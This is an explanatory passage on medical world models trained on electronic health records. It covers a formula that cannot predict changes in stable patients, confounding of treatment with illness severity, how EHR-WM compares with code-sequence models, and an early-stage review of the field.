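If a patient's state didn't change between the last two windows, the bracket in this formula is zero, and the model predicts no change whatever drug the patient receives. It can't predict, for example, that a stable patient's potassium will rise on a new medicine. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also warn that simulations with different drugs don't estimate the drugs' causal effects. Doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, so the model may associate a treatment with the illness that prompted it.

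EHR-WM was competitive with much larger code-sequence models on some tasks and worse on others. It has no language component, because its encoder is a small network that accepts only a fixed set of common variables. An encoder like PORTER's could let such a model take in events from any hospital that provides readable descriptions of them, but the EHR-WM experiments did not include one. Research on medical world models is also at an early stage. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition, most of them tested only on past data.
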